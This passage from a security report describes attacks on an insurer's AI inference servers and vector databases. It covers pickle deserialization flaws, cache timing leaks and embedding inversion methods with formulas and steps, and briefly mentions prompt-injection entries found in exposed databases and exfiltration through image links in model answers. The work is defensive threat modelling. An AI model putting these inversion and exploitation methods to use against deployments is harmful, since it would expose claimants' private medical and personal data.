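| Meta Llama Stack, CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON, a text format for data |
| vLLM, CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM, CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check called HMAC to each message |
| Modular Max Server, CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with MessagePack, a compact data format |
| SGLang | Made incomplete fixes |
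| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve, a research project | Left the flaw in place |

Switching to JSON or MessagePack is the strongest of these protections, because neither format contains instructions to run. With HMAC, the sender uses a secret key to compute a short code from each message, and the receiver rejects the message if the code doesn't match. This keeps out outsiders, but the workers share the key, so an attacker who has taken over one worker could presumably use the key to run code on the others.

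SGLang has had the same problem repeatedly. In March 2026 researchers reported that one of its components accepted pickle messages from any network, whatever address the operator had chosen. CERT/CC says version 0.5.10 fixed this. Antiproof reported a similar flaw, CVE-2026-7301, that same month in the scheduler for SGLang's image and video generation mode. The second flaw affects versions from 0.5.5 onwards, and CERT/CC knew of no patch on 18 May.

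CERT/CC says the scheduler accepts connections from other machines by default. Antiproof says the code accepts only local connections by default, but every serving example in SGLang's installation guide changes this setting. Under either account, a team that follows the guide ends up with a scheduler that accepts connections from other machines.

In July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described the same mistake in an optional backup component. SGLang's developers have started moving to MessagePack, but pickle was still the default for internal messages.

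The mistake has also spread to software that works alongside inference servers. LMCache stores partly processed prompts so that servers such as vLLM can reuse them. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that an attacker can run code on LMCache's standalone cache server by sending one network message. On the official container images, that code runs as root, the account with full control of the container.

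Replacing pickle doesn't prevent attacks through an open port. llama.cpp, which is written in C and C++, has an optional server for distributing work across machines. A faulty size check in that server let an attacker overwrite memory and potentially run code (Faisal, 2026, *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*).

### Robots that receive pickle messages

LeRobot, Hugging Face's robotics software, can split work between a robot and a more powerful machine. The robot sends camera images and sensor readings to a *policy server*, which runs the model and returns movements. Both sides unpacked these messages with pickle, and the connection had no login or encryption. NVD therefore lists both the server and the robot as vulnerable to CVE-2026-25874 in versions up to 0.5.1.

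The server checked the type of the object it received only after unpacking it. Resecurity's *CVE-2026-25874* explains that any malicious code had already run by then. The programmers had also added comments that silenced an automatic warning about pickle. The attack requires access to the policy server's port. In Resecurity's test, the server was set to accept connections on every network interface.

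A researcher reported the flaw in December 2025. According to The Hacker News (2026), the project's technical lead replied that LeRobot had mainly been a research tool, so secure deployment had not been a strong focus. The developers planned a fix for version 0.6.0. Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026) announced that version on 7 July without mentioning the flaw, so operators should confirm the fix in the code.

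### Which servers are exposed

An attacker always needs a network path to the server. The table separates flaws in the ordinary API, which users must be able to reach, from flaws that can be exploited only if an optional feature or an internal port is open to other machines.

| Exposure | Flaw | Affected versions | What else must be in use | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | vLLM, CVE-2025-62164 | From 0.10.2 | Nothing | 0.11.1 |
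| Ordinary API | vLLM, CVE-2026-22778 | From 0.8.3 | A video model | 0.14.1 |
| Ordinary API | LMDeploy, CVE-2026-33626 | Up to 0.12.2 | A model that accepts images | 0.12.3 |
| Ordinary API | Triton, three flaws | Before 25.07 | The Python backend | 25.07 |
| Optional feature | SGLang, CVE-2026-7304 | From 0.4.1.post7 | Custom logit processors | No patch on 18 May 2026 |
| Internal port | SGLang, CVE-2026-7301 | From 0.5.5 | Image and video generation mode | No patch on 18 May 2026 |
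| Internal port | LMCache, CVE-2026-105192 | 0.3.9 to 0.5.5 | The standalone cache server | No patch on 7 October 2026 |
| Internal port | llama.cpp, CVE-2026-137567 | Builds b11450 to b12657 | The server for sharing work | b12658 |
| Internal port | LeRobot, CVE-2026-25874 | Up to 0.5.1 | A remote policy server | Unconfirmed |

LMCache accepts only local connections by default, but its example file for Kubernetes opens the port on every network interface. The insurer should therefore check which ports are open on its running servers rather than rely on the default.

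Estimates of the number of exposed servers are poor. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ ports open to the internet, some clearly belonging to inference servers in live use, but ZeroMQ has many other uses, so this isn't a count of vulnerable AI servers. OX Security's title refers to "millions of AI servers", but the only large number it gives is vLLM's 3 million downloads a month, which doesn't show how many servers run vLLM or how many of those run a video model.

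### How quickly attackers act

Sysdig's report on LMDeploy is first-hand evidence of how soon an attack can follow an advisory. The company put a vulnerable server online as a decoy and recorded what happened.

| Time (UTC), April 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 April, 15:09 | An advisory appears in LMDeploy's own repository |
| 20 April, 21:16 | NVD creates a record |
| 21 April, 15:04 | GitHub adds the advisory to its main database |
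| 22 April, 03:35 | The first attack reaches Sysdig's decoy |

Sysdig's headline figure of 12 hours and 31 minutes is the time from the advisory's publication in GitHub's main database to the first attack on Sysdig's decoy. The gap was about three and a half days from the first public advisory, which appeared in LMDeploy's own repository. Sysdig chose the later date because advisories in individual repositories are hard to search for, but an attacker who watched LMDeploy's repository could have started sooner. The decoy also went online only after an advisory appeared, so it couldn't have recorded any earlier attacks.

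The attacker made ten requests in about eight and a half minutes. In the first, the attacker tried to get the server's cloud credentials from the metadata service. In others, the attacker looked for databases on the same machine, tested whether the server could contact an outside site, and tried a management command that disconnects workers. No exploit code was publicly available, but the advisory named the vulnerable file and parameter, which was probably enough for someone to write one.

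One attack on a decoy shows that monthly updates may be too slow even for a less popular server, though it doesn't show how many real servers attackers have broken into. Because the insurer can't always upgrade within hours, it needs limits on what a vulnerable server can reach until it is upgraded.

### Several users on one server

Companies often share servers because GPUs are expensive. The groups sharing a server, called *tenants*, might be customers of a cloud provider or departments of the insurer. How well tenants are separated depends on what they share.

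| Arrangement | What separates the tenants |
|---|---|
| One server process | Only the server's own code |
| Separate containers taking turns on one GPU | The operating system and GPU driver |
| Separate containers on hardware partitions of one GPU | The same, plus hardware limits on each tenant's GPU memory |
| Separate virtual machines, each with its own GPU | The software that runs the virtual machines |
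| Separate physical machines | The network |

If tenants share one server process, an attacker who runs code in it can read every tenant's prompts. Separate containers prevent this unless the attacker can escape from one. Wiz found two vulnerabilities that allow such an escape, CVE-2024-0132 and CVE-2025-23266, in the NVIDIA software that gives containers access to GPUs. Exploiting either required a specially prepared container image, so they were more dangerous for cloud providers, which run images supplied by customers, than for the insurer, which builds its own.

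Tenants can also learn about one another without running any code, through the timing leak mentioned earlier. It occurs because the server reuses stored results when a new prompt starts the same way as a recent one. If a server processes 10,000 prompt tokens a second, an uncached prompt of 2,000 tokens takes 0.2 seconds to process before the answer starts, while a fully cached one takes almost no time.

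Testing for a small detail, such as one claimant's name, is much harder than testing for a long, predictable document. Processing 16 tokens takes only 1.6 milliseconds at that speed, so ordinary network delays may hide the time a cache hit saves. The attacker also can't simply repeat the test, because the first attempt puts the guess in the cache and makes every later attempt fast.

vLLM can separate tenants' caches with a *cache salt*, a value that the server combines with the prompt when it looks for stored results. Only requests with the same salt share results. The gateway, rather than the user, should set it, because a user who knew another tenant's salt could use that tenant's cache. Even this protection had a flaw. Before vLLM 0.30.0, a malformed salt could crash servers that used LMCache's standalone mode.

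LMCache may leak data more directly. On 6 October 2026 a GitHub user reported that anyone could read other tenants' cached data without logging in, but The Hacker News found no confirmation from the developers.

### An isolated design

The insurer can't prevent every flaw in vLLM, but it can arrange its network and permissions so that a compromised worker is of little use to an attacker.

1. **A gateway in front.** Users and applications connect to a *gateway*, a program that checks their identity, limits the size and number of their requests, and forwards only permitted types. It blocks management commands and prompt embeddings. If a model needs images or video, a separate container with no credentials fetches and decodes them.
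2. **No standing credentials.** A short-lived container fetches the model, as Intel's guide suggests. The application searches the vector database itself and sends the worker only the passages it needs.
3. **Read-only weights.** The worker can read the model files but not change them. Replacing the model means starting a new container, which repeats the signature check.
4. **Private worker networks.** Only machines that share one model can exchange worker messages. If the model fits on one machine, the insurer closes those ports.
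5. **An egress allow-list.** Workers can contact only a few named addresses, such as the insurer's log server. Allowing a whole cloud storage service would be a mistake, because an attacker could upload stolen data to an account of their own there.

The gateway needs protection too. *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports that LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, had two flaws that let any user gain administrator access. Version 1.83.9 fixed both. A gateway like this often stores the keys for every AI provider a company uses, but the insurer runs its own model, so its gateway shouldn't need any.

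On Amazon's cloud, Sysdig also recommends a newer version of the metadata service, which requires a session token before it supplies credentials. The LMDeploy attacker couldn't have obtained a token, because the flaw allowed only simple requests to read an address. An attacker who can run code on the worker may be able to request one, so the worker should have no cloud permissions to steal.

### One compromised worker at the insurer

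Suppose an attacker uses an unknown flaw in vLLM to run code on one of the insurer's five machines. The insurer's staff ask 10,000 questions a day, spread evenly, and each prompt includes five passages from the claim files.

| What the attacker wants | Without these measures | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Claim files | All 2 million passages, using a database password stored on the worker | Only passages in prompts that this worker handles |
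| Cloud credentials | Whatever the machine's cloud account can access | None |
| The other four machines | Possibly all of them, through worker messages | None, if each machine serves the model alone |
| The stored model | Altered weights that load again after every restart | Changes in memory only, which a restart removes |
| A way to send data out | Any site on the internet | Only permitted addresses, and the worker's answers |
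| False answers to staff | Possible | Still possible |

This worker handles 2,000 questions a day, so the attacker would see at most 10,000 passages daily, or 0.5% of the collection. That could still include hundreds of people's medical details. The insurer would have to report and investigate the breach, but it would be far smaller than the loss of the whole database.

An egress allow-list doesn't block the server's own answers. An attacker who can also use the chat application could ask a question and receive stolen text in reply. The worker could add an image link with stolen text in its address to someone else's answer, and that person's browser would send the text out when it loaded the image. The application should display answers as plain text so that the browser doesn't load such images. Plain text doesn't prevent false answers, so adjusters still need to see the original passages.

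### What the isolation costs

Most of these measures take staff time rather than computing power. Someone has to maintain the gateway and update the allow-list whenever a new service needs access. The insurer also needs at least two gateways, or one failure would cut off all five servers. Short-lived credentials create a similar dependency, because a new worker can't fetch its model if the service that issues the credentials is down.

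Read-only weights rule out some convenient features, such as adding an adapter to a running server. This matters little to the insurer, which changes its model a few times a year. A company that serves adapters for hundreds of customers might need to keep the command for adding them and restrict it to one trusted management program.

Separating tenants can be much more expensive. Suppose five departments each need 40% of a GPU at their busiest. If they share, two GPUs are enough even when all five are busiest at once, but giving each department its own GPU takes five. The insurer might reasonably put the department that handles medical letters on a separate server and let the other four share. Those four would still need two GPUs (4 × 40% = 160%), bringing the total to three.

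### Hardware-protected execution

None of these measures protects data from whoever controls the physical machine, such as a cloud provider's administrator. *Confidential computing* is meant to do this by having the processor encrypt a virtual machine's memory, so that the host's operating system and administrators can't read it. Some recent NVIDIA GPUs extend the protection to model weights and prompts on the GPU.

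Before sending any data, the customer needs evidence that the protected machine is running the right software. In a process called *attestation*, the hardware produces a signed report containing hashes of the software it started. The customer's key service compares these hashes with the expected ones and releases the key for the encrypted model only if they match. Every software update changes the expected hashes, so someone has to keep them current.

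Confidential computing would have done little against the flaws described above. Code that an attacker runs inside vLLM is also inside the protected machine, where it can read the prompts unencrypted. Confidential computing also slows data transfer between the processor and the GPU, so the insurer should measure the slowdown with its own model before committing to it.

If the insurer runs its servers in its own building, confidential computing is probably not worth the effort. It makes more sense if the insurer rents GPUs and its regulator, or the hospitals that send it medical letters, won't allow the cloud provider to read those letters. The insurer would then also have to protect the vector database, because it holds embeddings of the same letters.

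## How stored embeddings reveal text

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) showed that text can sometbe recovered from its embedding, especially if the text is short. This is a risk for companies that keep text on their own machines and send only embeddings to a hosted vector database. They assume that the host can't read anything, because to a person the embedding of a doctor's letter, for example, is 1,536 meaningless numbers. Since 2023, other researchers have reduced what an attacker needs.

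### Finding the text that fits a vector

Suppose an attacker has a stolen vector *e* and can use the embedding model *f* that produced it. The attacker can't run *f* backwards, but can embed any guess *x* and measure how close the result comes to *e*. Embedding inversion is a search for the best guess:

*x̂* = argmax over *x* of cos(*f*(*x*), *e*)

Here cos is cosine similarity, which the database also uses for its own searches, and argmax selects the text with the highest similarity. In a toy model that represents each text with only two numbers, a stolen vector might be (0.6, 0.8).

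| Guess | Its embedding | Similarity to the stolen vector |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen bicycle | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.60 |
| Burst pipe, claim refused | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 |
| Burst pipe, claim paid | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 |

An embedding of 1,536 numbers has enough possible values to give every 32-token text its own vector. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000³², or about 10¹⁵⁰, possible texts of that length. Keeping only the plus or minus sign of each number in the vector would still allow 2¹⁵³⁶, or about 10⁴⁶², patterns. If an embedding had only two numbers, many unrelated texts would have almost the same embedding, so even a perfect match would be weak evidence of the original text.

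A model that gave every text the same vector would reveal nothing about the texts, but it would also be useless for search. An insurer's adjusters, for example, need a search that can tell a paid claim from a refused one, so the vectors have to record the difference. In their experiments, Morris and colleagues found no evidence that different texts with nearly identical embeddings were a problem for the attacker.

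The attacker's main difficulty is that 10¹⁵⁰ possible texts are too many to try. The methods below narrow the search in different ways to a tiny set of likely texts.

### Which data inversion can reach

A warning that embeddings leak "the data" could refer to any of the following.

| Data | Example at the insurer | Can inversion reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Passages stored for search | Doctors' letters and settlement notes | Yes |
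| A training set that someone has indexed | Claim letters for fine-tuning the chat model, which an engineer loaded into the database to find duplicates | Yes, because each letter now has a vector |
| The embedding model's own training data | Text that its developer collected before publishing it | No, because the database holds no vectors for it |

The engineer may have needed the indexed training set for only one afternoon and can easily forget it. It may contain letters that the search application was never supposed to show anyone.

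An attacker who wants the embedding model's training data has to study the model instead of the database. Morris and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Abdalla and colleagues, who recovered patients' full names from word embeddings trained on medical data. Those vectors, one per word, were themselves the product of training. (Checking whether one known text is in a collection is a different attack again, a membership test.)

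### Vec2Text

Morris and colleagues called their method Vec2Text. To prepare, the attacker embeds about 5 million public texts with the target model, then uses the results to train two networks, one that guesses a text from its vector and one that corrects the guesses. At OpenAI's 2023 prices, embedding 5 million texts of 70 tokens each cost $35. Training took up to two days on four graphics processors.

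For each stolen vector, the attack then works like this.

1. The guessing network writes a first attempt.
2. The attacker embeds that attempt with the target model.
3. The correcting network takes the stolen vector, the attempt's vector, the difference between the two and the attempt's words, and writes a better version.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3, up to 50 times in the published tests. The strongest version follows several attempts at once and keeps those whose vectors lie closest to the stolen one.

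One test sentence gave the birth date and birthplace of Nabo Gass, a German painter born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen.

| Round | Date in the attempt | Town in the attempt | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | 0.85 |
| 2 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | 0.99 |
| 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | 0.99 |
| 4 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | 1.00 |

The third attempt was missing only a comma. Most of the improvement came from re-embedding. In one comparison, 52.0% of texts matched the original exactly after 50 rounds with re-embedding, compared with 4.2% without it.

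The results depended heavily on the model and the text. The last column below shows *token F1*, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of recovered tokens that are correct with the share of original tokens that were recovered, ignoring token order.

| Embedding model | Text | Length in tokens | Exactly recovered | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | Wikipedia | 32 | 92.0% | 99 |
| OpenAI's ada-002 | Web passages | About 32 | 60.9% | 96 |
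| OpenAI's ada-002 | Web passages | About 81 | 8.0% | 84 |
| GTR-base | Clinical notes | Up to 32 | 26.0% | 81 |

The often-quoted 92% is the best case, because the researchers tested that inverter on the same kind of Wikipedia text they had trained it on. The clinical notes are more relevant to the insurer. The attack recovered only about a quarter of them word for word, but it recovered 89% of the full names in them. Other researchers had inserted these invented names into anonymised records, and every note in the test contained at least one.

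In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated Morris and colleagues' main experiments and got similar results, though accuracy fell as texts grew longer. They used the published inverters from that work, so they confirmed the attack's performance but did not reproduce the training. They also took hard passwords from a leaked list and recovered some of them from their embeddings, even though passwords have little meaning for an embedding model to capture. If an adjuster pastes a customer's password into a claim note, the note's embedding may reveal the password.

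### Newer commercial models

GTR-base dates from 2021, and OpenAI has released newer models since ada-002. Elaasar and Lopes tested Vec2Text on two commercial models, with GTR-base for comparison, in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026). Each of five categories had 800 English texts of 60 to 80 characters, about the length of a one-line claim note. The table shows how many texts Vec2Text recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

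| Text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased general instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short code snippets | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The texts in the top row were ordinary chatbot requests that contained words such as "doctor" or "symptom", so the row doesn't show that medical records are especially exposed. Many of the requests may also follow stock patterns like "What are the symptoms of...", which a language model can partly fill in by itself. Elaasar and Lopes did not test how often the inverter would succeed without the right vector or measure how well it recovered names or numbers.

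An attacker who searched longer might also recover more text. This test allowed only five corrections and followed one attempt at a time, whereas the 92% result came from 50 rounds with several attempts at once. GTR-base's exact-recovery rate on Wikipedia text was 92% in 2023 but 9% here, where the training set and passages also differed. The rate depends on the test as well as the model, so a company can't choose a safe embedding model by comparing such figures.

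Limiting how often people can query the embedding model won't necessarily stop inversion. Xiao (2026), in *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models*, describes an inverter that needs the target model only to prepare training data from 2 million texts, not during the attack. The inverter starts with every token blank and fills in all positions together over eight passes. On 32-token texts embedded with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, it got 81.3% of tokens right, or about six wrong per text.

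### Aligning two models with about 1,000 pairs

Training a new inverter for every embedding model is slow. *ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025) describes an attack that avoids most of this work. The attacker trains one text generator on 150,000 public texts, using their own embedding model, which took three hours on one graphics processor. To attack someone else's vectors, the attacker only has to convert them into the form the generator was trained on.

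The conversion needs some texts for which the attacker has both vectors. These could come from a leak, or the attacker could make them by querying the target model. The attacker puts the target model's vectors into the rows of a table *V* and their own model's vectors into the rows of *A*. The aim is a matrix *W* that makes *VW* as close as possible to *A*, measured by the sum of squared differences. The solution is a standard formula:

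*W* = (*V*ᵀ*V*)⁻¹*V*ᵀ*A*

The attacker multiplies a stolen vector by *W* and gives the result to the generator. With 1,000 pairs and 1,536 numbers per vector, many matrices fit the pairs exactly, and the ordinary inverse in the formula doesn't exist. Using a *pseudo-inverse* instead gives the smallest matrix that fits.

Chen and colleagues scored the results with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 100 and is based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the original and reconstructed texts. With 1,000 pairs, the attack scored between 38 and 46, depending on the target model, and about 41 for two OpenAI models. The generator scored only 54 on the attacker's own embeddings, so much of the error came from writing the text rather than converting the vectors. Vec2Text, trained on the same 1,000 pairs, scored below 20.

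Chen and colleagues also call the attack partially successful with a single pair. That seems generous, because the attack scored about 10 with one pair, while random vectors scored 7.

The attack can also work across languages, though less accurately, so an attacker who can't read the original text may still learn roughly what it says. When the researchers gave an English generator the embedding of a French phrase about an organic compound containing only carbon, it produced an English phrase about a chemical compound composed of carbon.

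### Searching without a trained inverter

*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes ZSinvert, a method that uses an ordinary language model to guess the text behind a stolen embedding. ZSinvert builds a sentence one token at a time. The language model proposes 30 ways to continue each unfinished sentence, and the attacker embeds all of them and keeps the 30 closest to the stolen vector. The attacker then prompts the language model for sentences similar to the best result and searches again. A correction model turns the candidates into a final text. The attacker trains this model once and can reuse it against other embedding models.

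At these settings, each added token can require 900 embeddings (30 × 30), so one pass over a 32-token text can take nearly 29,000. An online service might notice so many requests, but if the embedding model can be downloaded, the attacker can run the whole search privately. The search took about 90 seconds per text on one graphics processor. ZSinvert reached a token F1 between 50 and 60 on web passages.

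*Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that also builds a text token by token, but needs fewer queries because it estimates most of the target model's outputs.

1. A language model suggests possible next tokens.
2. The attacker embeds the extended guesses with a local model and uses a matrix *W* to estimate the vectors that the target model would return.
3. The attacker sends only the most promising guesses to the target model.
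4. The attacker uses the answers to improve *W*, then estimates the remaining guesses again.
5. The ten guesses with the best combination of likely wording and similarity to the stolen vector go on to the next round.

To find *W*, the attacker uses *ridge regression*. The rows of *A* now hold the local model's vectors for all guesses sent so far, and the rows of *V* hold the target model's answers:

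*W* = (*A*ᵀ*A* + *λI*)⁻¹*A*ᵀ*V*

*I* is the identity matrix, and *λ*, which was 0.1 in the tests, keeps the entries of *W* small so that a few early guesses don't produce an extreme result. For example, suppose each vector has one number, two guesses have local values of 1 and 2, and the target model returns 2 and 4.2. Then *W* = (1 × 2 + 2 × 4.2) / (1² + 2² + 0.1) = 10.4 / 5.1, or about 2.04. Without *λ* it would be 2.08. *λ* has less effect as more answers arrive.

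Reconstructing each text took about 2,180 queries containing 13,880 tokens in total, which would cost about a seventh of a cent at the 2023 price above. The attacker needs no leaked pairs and doesn't have to know what the texts are about. Against text-embedding-3-small, Zero2Text had a ROUGE-L score of about 25.6 on both general web passages and medical abstracts, while ALGEN scored about 14 on each.

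The comparison favoured Zero2Text because Kim and colleagues gave the other methods only 1,000 pairs, from a different kind of text, whereas Vec2Text normally trains on millions. The results suggest that Zero2Text suits an attacker with little preparation, but they don't show that it can replace a fully trained inverter. The study also reports no exact-recovery rate.

### Translating vectors from an unknown model

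*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares several reconstruction attacks and finds that all of them need either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and vectors. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, found a way to attack vectors even when a company has trained its own embedding model and kept it secret. Their method, vec2vec, translates vectors from the unknown model into those of a known one, so that the attacker can use an existing inversion method.

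Two embedding models may give the same letter about a back injury completely different numbers, but both will probably place it near other letters about back injuries and far from quotes for roof tiles. Given enough vectors from each model, an attacker can use this similarity to line up the two arrangements without knowing what any of the stolen vectors represents, much as someone could match two unlabelled maps of the same country by its coastline.

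The attacker trains a translator *F*₁ from the unknown model's vectors to the known model's, and another, *F*₂, in the opposite direction. Training favors translations that another network can't distinguish from the known model's real vectors. It also favors translations that roughly preserve the similarities between pairs of vectors and that can be reversed, so that *F*₂(*F*₁(*e*)) ≈ *e* for a vector *e*.

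In a typical test, the researchers translated a vector and checked whether the right text's vector was the closest of 8,192 candidates. On Wikipedia text, it was closest at least 82% of the time for every pair of text-only models tested. Translators trained on Wikipedia did much worse on medical records, with rates from 1% to 60% when the two models came from different families. The rate also depended on the amount of stolen data. For one pair of models, 50,000 vectors from the unknown model gave 81%, close to the 92% from a million, but 10,000 gave only 1%.

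Jha and colleagues then ran ZSinvert on translated vectors from 50 emails sent at Enron, the failed energy company. For the best pairs of models, 80% of the outputs revealed some information about the original email, as judged by a language model. With only 50 emails, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. The information revealed could also be very limited. For example, one email to a man named John listed several trades, and the published extract of its reconstruction mentions future transactions and a "John G".

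The attack is still a good reason not to count a secret embedding model as protection. It gives a thief much less information than access to the original model would, but earlier methods would have given none. In another test on medical records, the ten best matches included a correct disease for 9% to 36% of records after translation between model families, and for 76% to 100% with the original model.

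| Method | What the attacker prepares | Access to the target model during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text | An inverter trained on millions of pairs | Yes |
| Xiao's inverter | An inverter trained on 2 million texts | None |
| ALGEN | A reusable generator and about 1,000 pairs | None |
| ZSinvert | A reusable correction model | Yes, for thousands of guesses |
| Zero2Text | Nothing specific to the target | Yes, about 2,180 queries per text |
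| vec2vec | A translator trained on a large set of stolen vectors | None |

### What partial recovery reveals

Most reconstructions are imperfect, but they can still do harm. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an email congratulating a coworker on becoming a managing director. The reconstruction was barely grammatical, but it included the promotion and the letters "MD". On Enron emails embedded with one model, ZSinvert's reconstructions had a token F1 of only 22, but the judge found that 92% of them leaked information. The judge only had to decide whether a reconstruction leaked *any* information, so the 92% figure is closer to a measure of how often the thief learns what an email is about.

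Attacks recover specific details less reliably. In Chen and colleagues' test on OpenAI's ada-002, ALGEN scored 34 out of 100 for recovering the names of organisations, 14 for dates and 0 for times of day. Vec2Text changed the surname "Arntson" to "Arpson" in a clinical note, though someone who knew the hospital's patients could probably correct the error. But ZSinvert recovered both numbers in a sentence about paying $450 to remove a 45-foot tree.

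Inverters can also add details that weren't in the original text. Zero2Text correctly identified the subject of one passage as BACnet, a communication protocol for buildings, but added that it was the most widely used one in the industry, which the passage didn't say. A thief who can query the embedding model can check a reconstruction by embedding it and comparing the result with the stolen embedding. A similarity of exactly 1 is strong evidence that every word is right, but 0.99 is much weaker evidence, as the second attempt at Nabo Gass's birth date shows. A blackmailer might not care whether a reconstructed diagnosis is true, and a false one could also harm a claimant.

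### Length and subject

Exact recovery becomes rare as texts get longer. Word overlap falls more slowly, as Vec2Text's results on several public collections show.

| Collection | Average length in tokens | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Quora | 16 | 99 |
| Climate-FEVER | 73 | 83 |
| FiQA | 104 | 64 |
| TREC-News | 128 | 52 |

These collections also differ in subject, so length doesn't explain the whole decline. A score of 52 is less revealing than it sounds, because common words and punctuation count towards it. On TREC-News, Vec2Text's uncorrected first guess already scored 35. ZSinvert's score stayed between 48 and 53 for texts of 16 to 128 tokens, probably because the method targets general meaning and recovers little exact wording even from short texts.

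Inversion is usually harder when the text covers a subject the attacker's generator wasn't trained on. When Chen and colleagues attacked web passages with a generator trained on another collection, ROUGE-L fell by about a quarter. A thief may be able to avoid this drop by training on similar public text, such as court judgments about insurance disputes, or by using Zero2Text, which fits its matrix separately for each stolen vector.

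### The insurer's stolen vectors

The insurer's 2 million vectors fit in a 12.3 GB file, which a thief could copy in about 16 minutes over a 100 Mbps connection.

Suppose a contractor takes a backup that contains only the vectors, unencrypted and with no added noise. (If the backup also contains the passages, the contractor can read them directly.) The embedding model came from a public hub, so the contractor can download it and run unlimited queries unobserved.

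Before inverting anything, the contractor could embed a phrase such as "diagnosed with depression" and find the nearest vectors, which would probably represent passages about depression. Inverting the 1,000 nearest with ZSinvert, at 90 seconds each, would take one graphics processor 25 hours. Inverting all 2 million would take one processor nearly six years, or 100 processors three weeks. A trained inverter like Xiao's would probably be much faster.

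| What the thief wants | What to expect |
|---|---|
| The subject of a passage | Usually recoverable |
| A one-line settlement note, word for word | Recoverable in some cases |
| Names in short notes | Often recoverable, sometimes misspelt |
| Amounts, dates and policy numbers | Some correct, some invented |
| A full-page doctor's letter, word for word | Very unlikely with the methods described here |
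| The claim that a passage belongs to | Only if the text identifies it, or the backup includes record numbers |
| The embedding model's training data | Not recoverable from this file |

Suppose 100,000 of the passages (5%) are notes of 32 tokens or fewer. If the thief could recover them as well as Vec2Text recovered the clinical notes, 26,000 (26%) would match the originals exactly. The real number could be very different, since the insurer uses a different embedding model and its staff write different notes. But even a rate of 1% would expose 1,000 notes word for word, and many others in part.

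Embedding longer passages would lose more detail, but the insurer shouldn't lengthen its passages for this reason alone, because search might get worse and a thief could still learn, for example, that a letter concerned a named claimant's back operation. The insurer also can't change a stolen embedding as it would a stolen password, so the thief can keep the file and try again whenever someone publishes a better method. The insurer should apply the same access rules and breach reporting to the vectors as to the claim files.

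### Photographs and faces

Image embeddings carry similar risks. *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* (2026) converts stolen image vectors with the same least-squares formula as ALGEN. vec2vec also works to some extent with CLIP, a model that embeds both images and text, though the main tests used only text and the translations with CLIP were usually less accurate.

Face embeddings need particular care. Morris and colleagues cite Vec2Face, a 2020 method that reconstructs faces from their embeddings. A thief may not need to reconstruct the face. Face recognition systems compare embeddings to tell whether two photographs show the same person, so a thief with the same model could compare a stolen embedding with photographs from social media and identify the person. If the insurer checks claimants' identities by comparing faces, it should keep the face embeddings out of its claims search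 database and delete each one after the check.

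## Access, queries and poisoned entries in vector databases

A thief who can read a vector database often doesn't need to invert the vectors, because many databases store each original passage next to its vector. The system uses the vector to find the passage, then gives the text to the chat model. Orca Security, a cloud security company, found diagnoses, national ID numbers, face recognition records and working passwords in databases that anyone on the internet could open without logging in. One database held a company's support tickets, in which customers had written passwords for their own accounts, and Orca used some of these passwords to log in to other platforms. LeakIX's *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026) describes an open database running Qdrant, a popular vector database program, that contained more than a hundred pages of internal documents about uranium mining.

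### How many databases are exposed

The best counts of exposed servers cover Chroma, an open-source vector database that requires no login by default. In April 2025, UpGuard (2025) found 1,170 Chroma servers reachable over the internet. It requested a list of each server's *collections*, or named groups of passages, and then their contents. Of these servers, 406 (35%) returned data, and the rest refused the request or had nothing to return. Empty servers may also lack a login, so the share without one was probably higher than 35%. Most of the 406 held little more than experiments, but one leaked personal details of creators on the design site Canva.

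In July Trend Micro (2025) reported more than 200 Chroma servers with no authentication. The company's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* (Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues) later reported 2,500 exposed servers in records from Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because the 2,500 includes servers that may require a login. UpGuard's count of 1,170 is a fairer comparison. By that measure the number of reachable servers seems to have roughly doubled, though this is uncertain because the Shodan records include any server seen between September and mid-December 2025.

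Girnus and colleagues also used a language model to classify a sample of the stored documents, without anyone reading them. The model classified some as containing personal or financial data, and a few dozen appeared to be prompt injection attacks. If it was right about the attacks, someone may already have tampered with the databases. The researchers advise taking these results "with a large pinch of salt".

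### Flaws in the login checks

A team that turns on authentication still depends on the database to enforce it. The table draws on INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64513* (2025) and *CVE-2026-26190* (2026) for Milvus, CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-25628* (2026) for Qdrant, and PointGuard AI's *AnythingLLM Exposes Vector Database API Key to Unauthenticated Users* for AnythingLLM, an application that can store its data in Qdrant.

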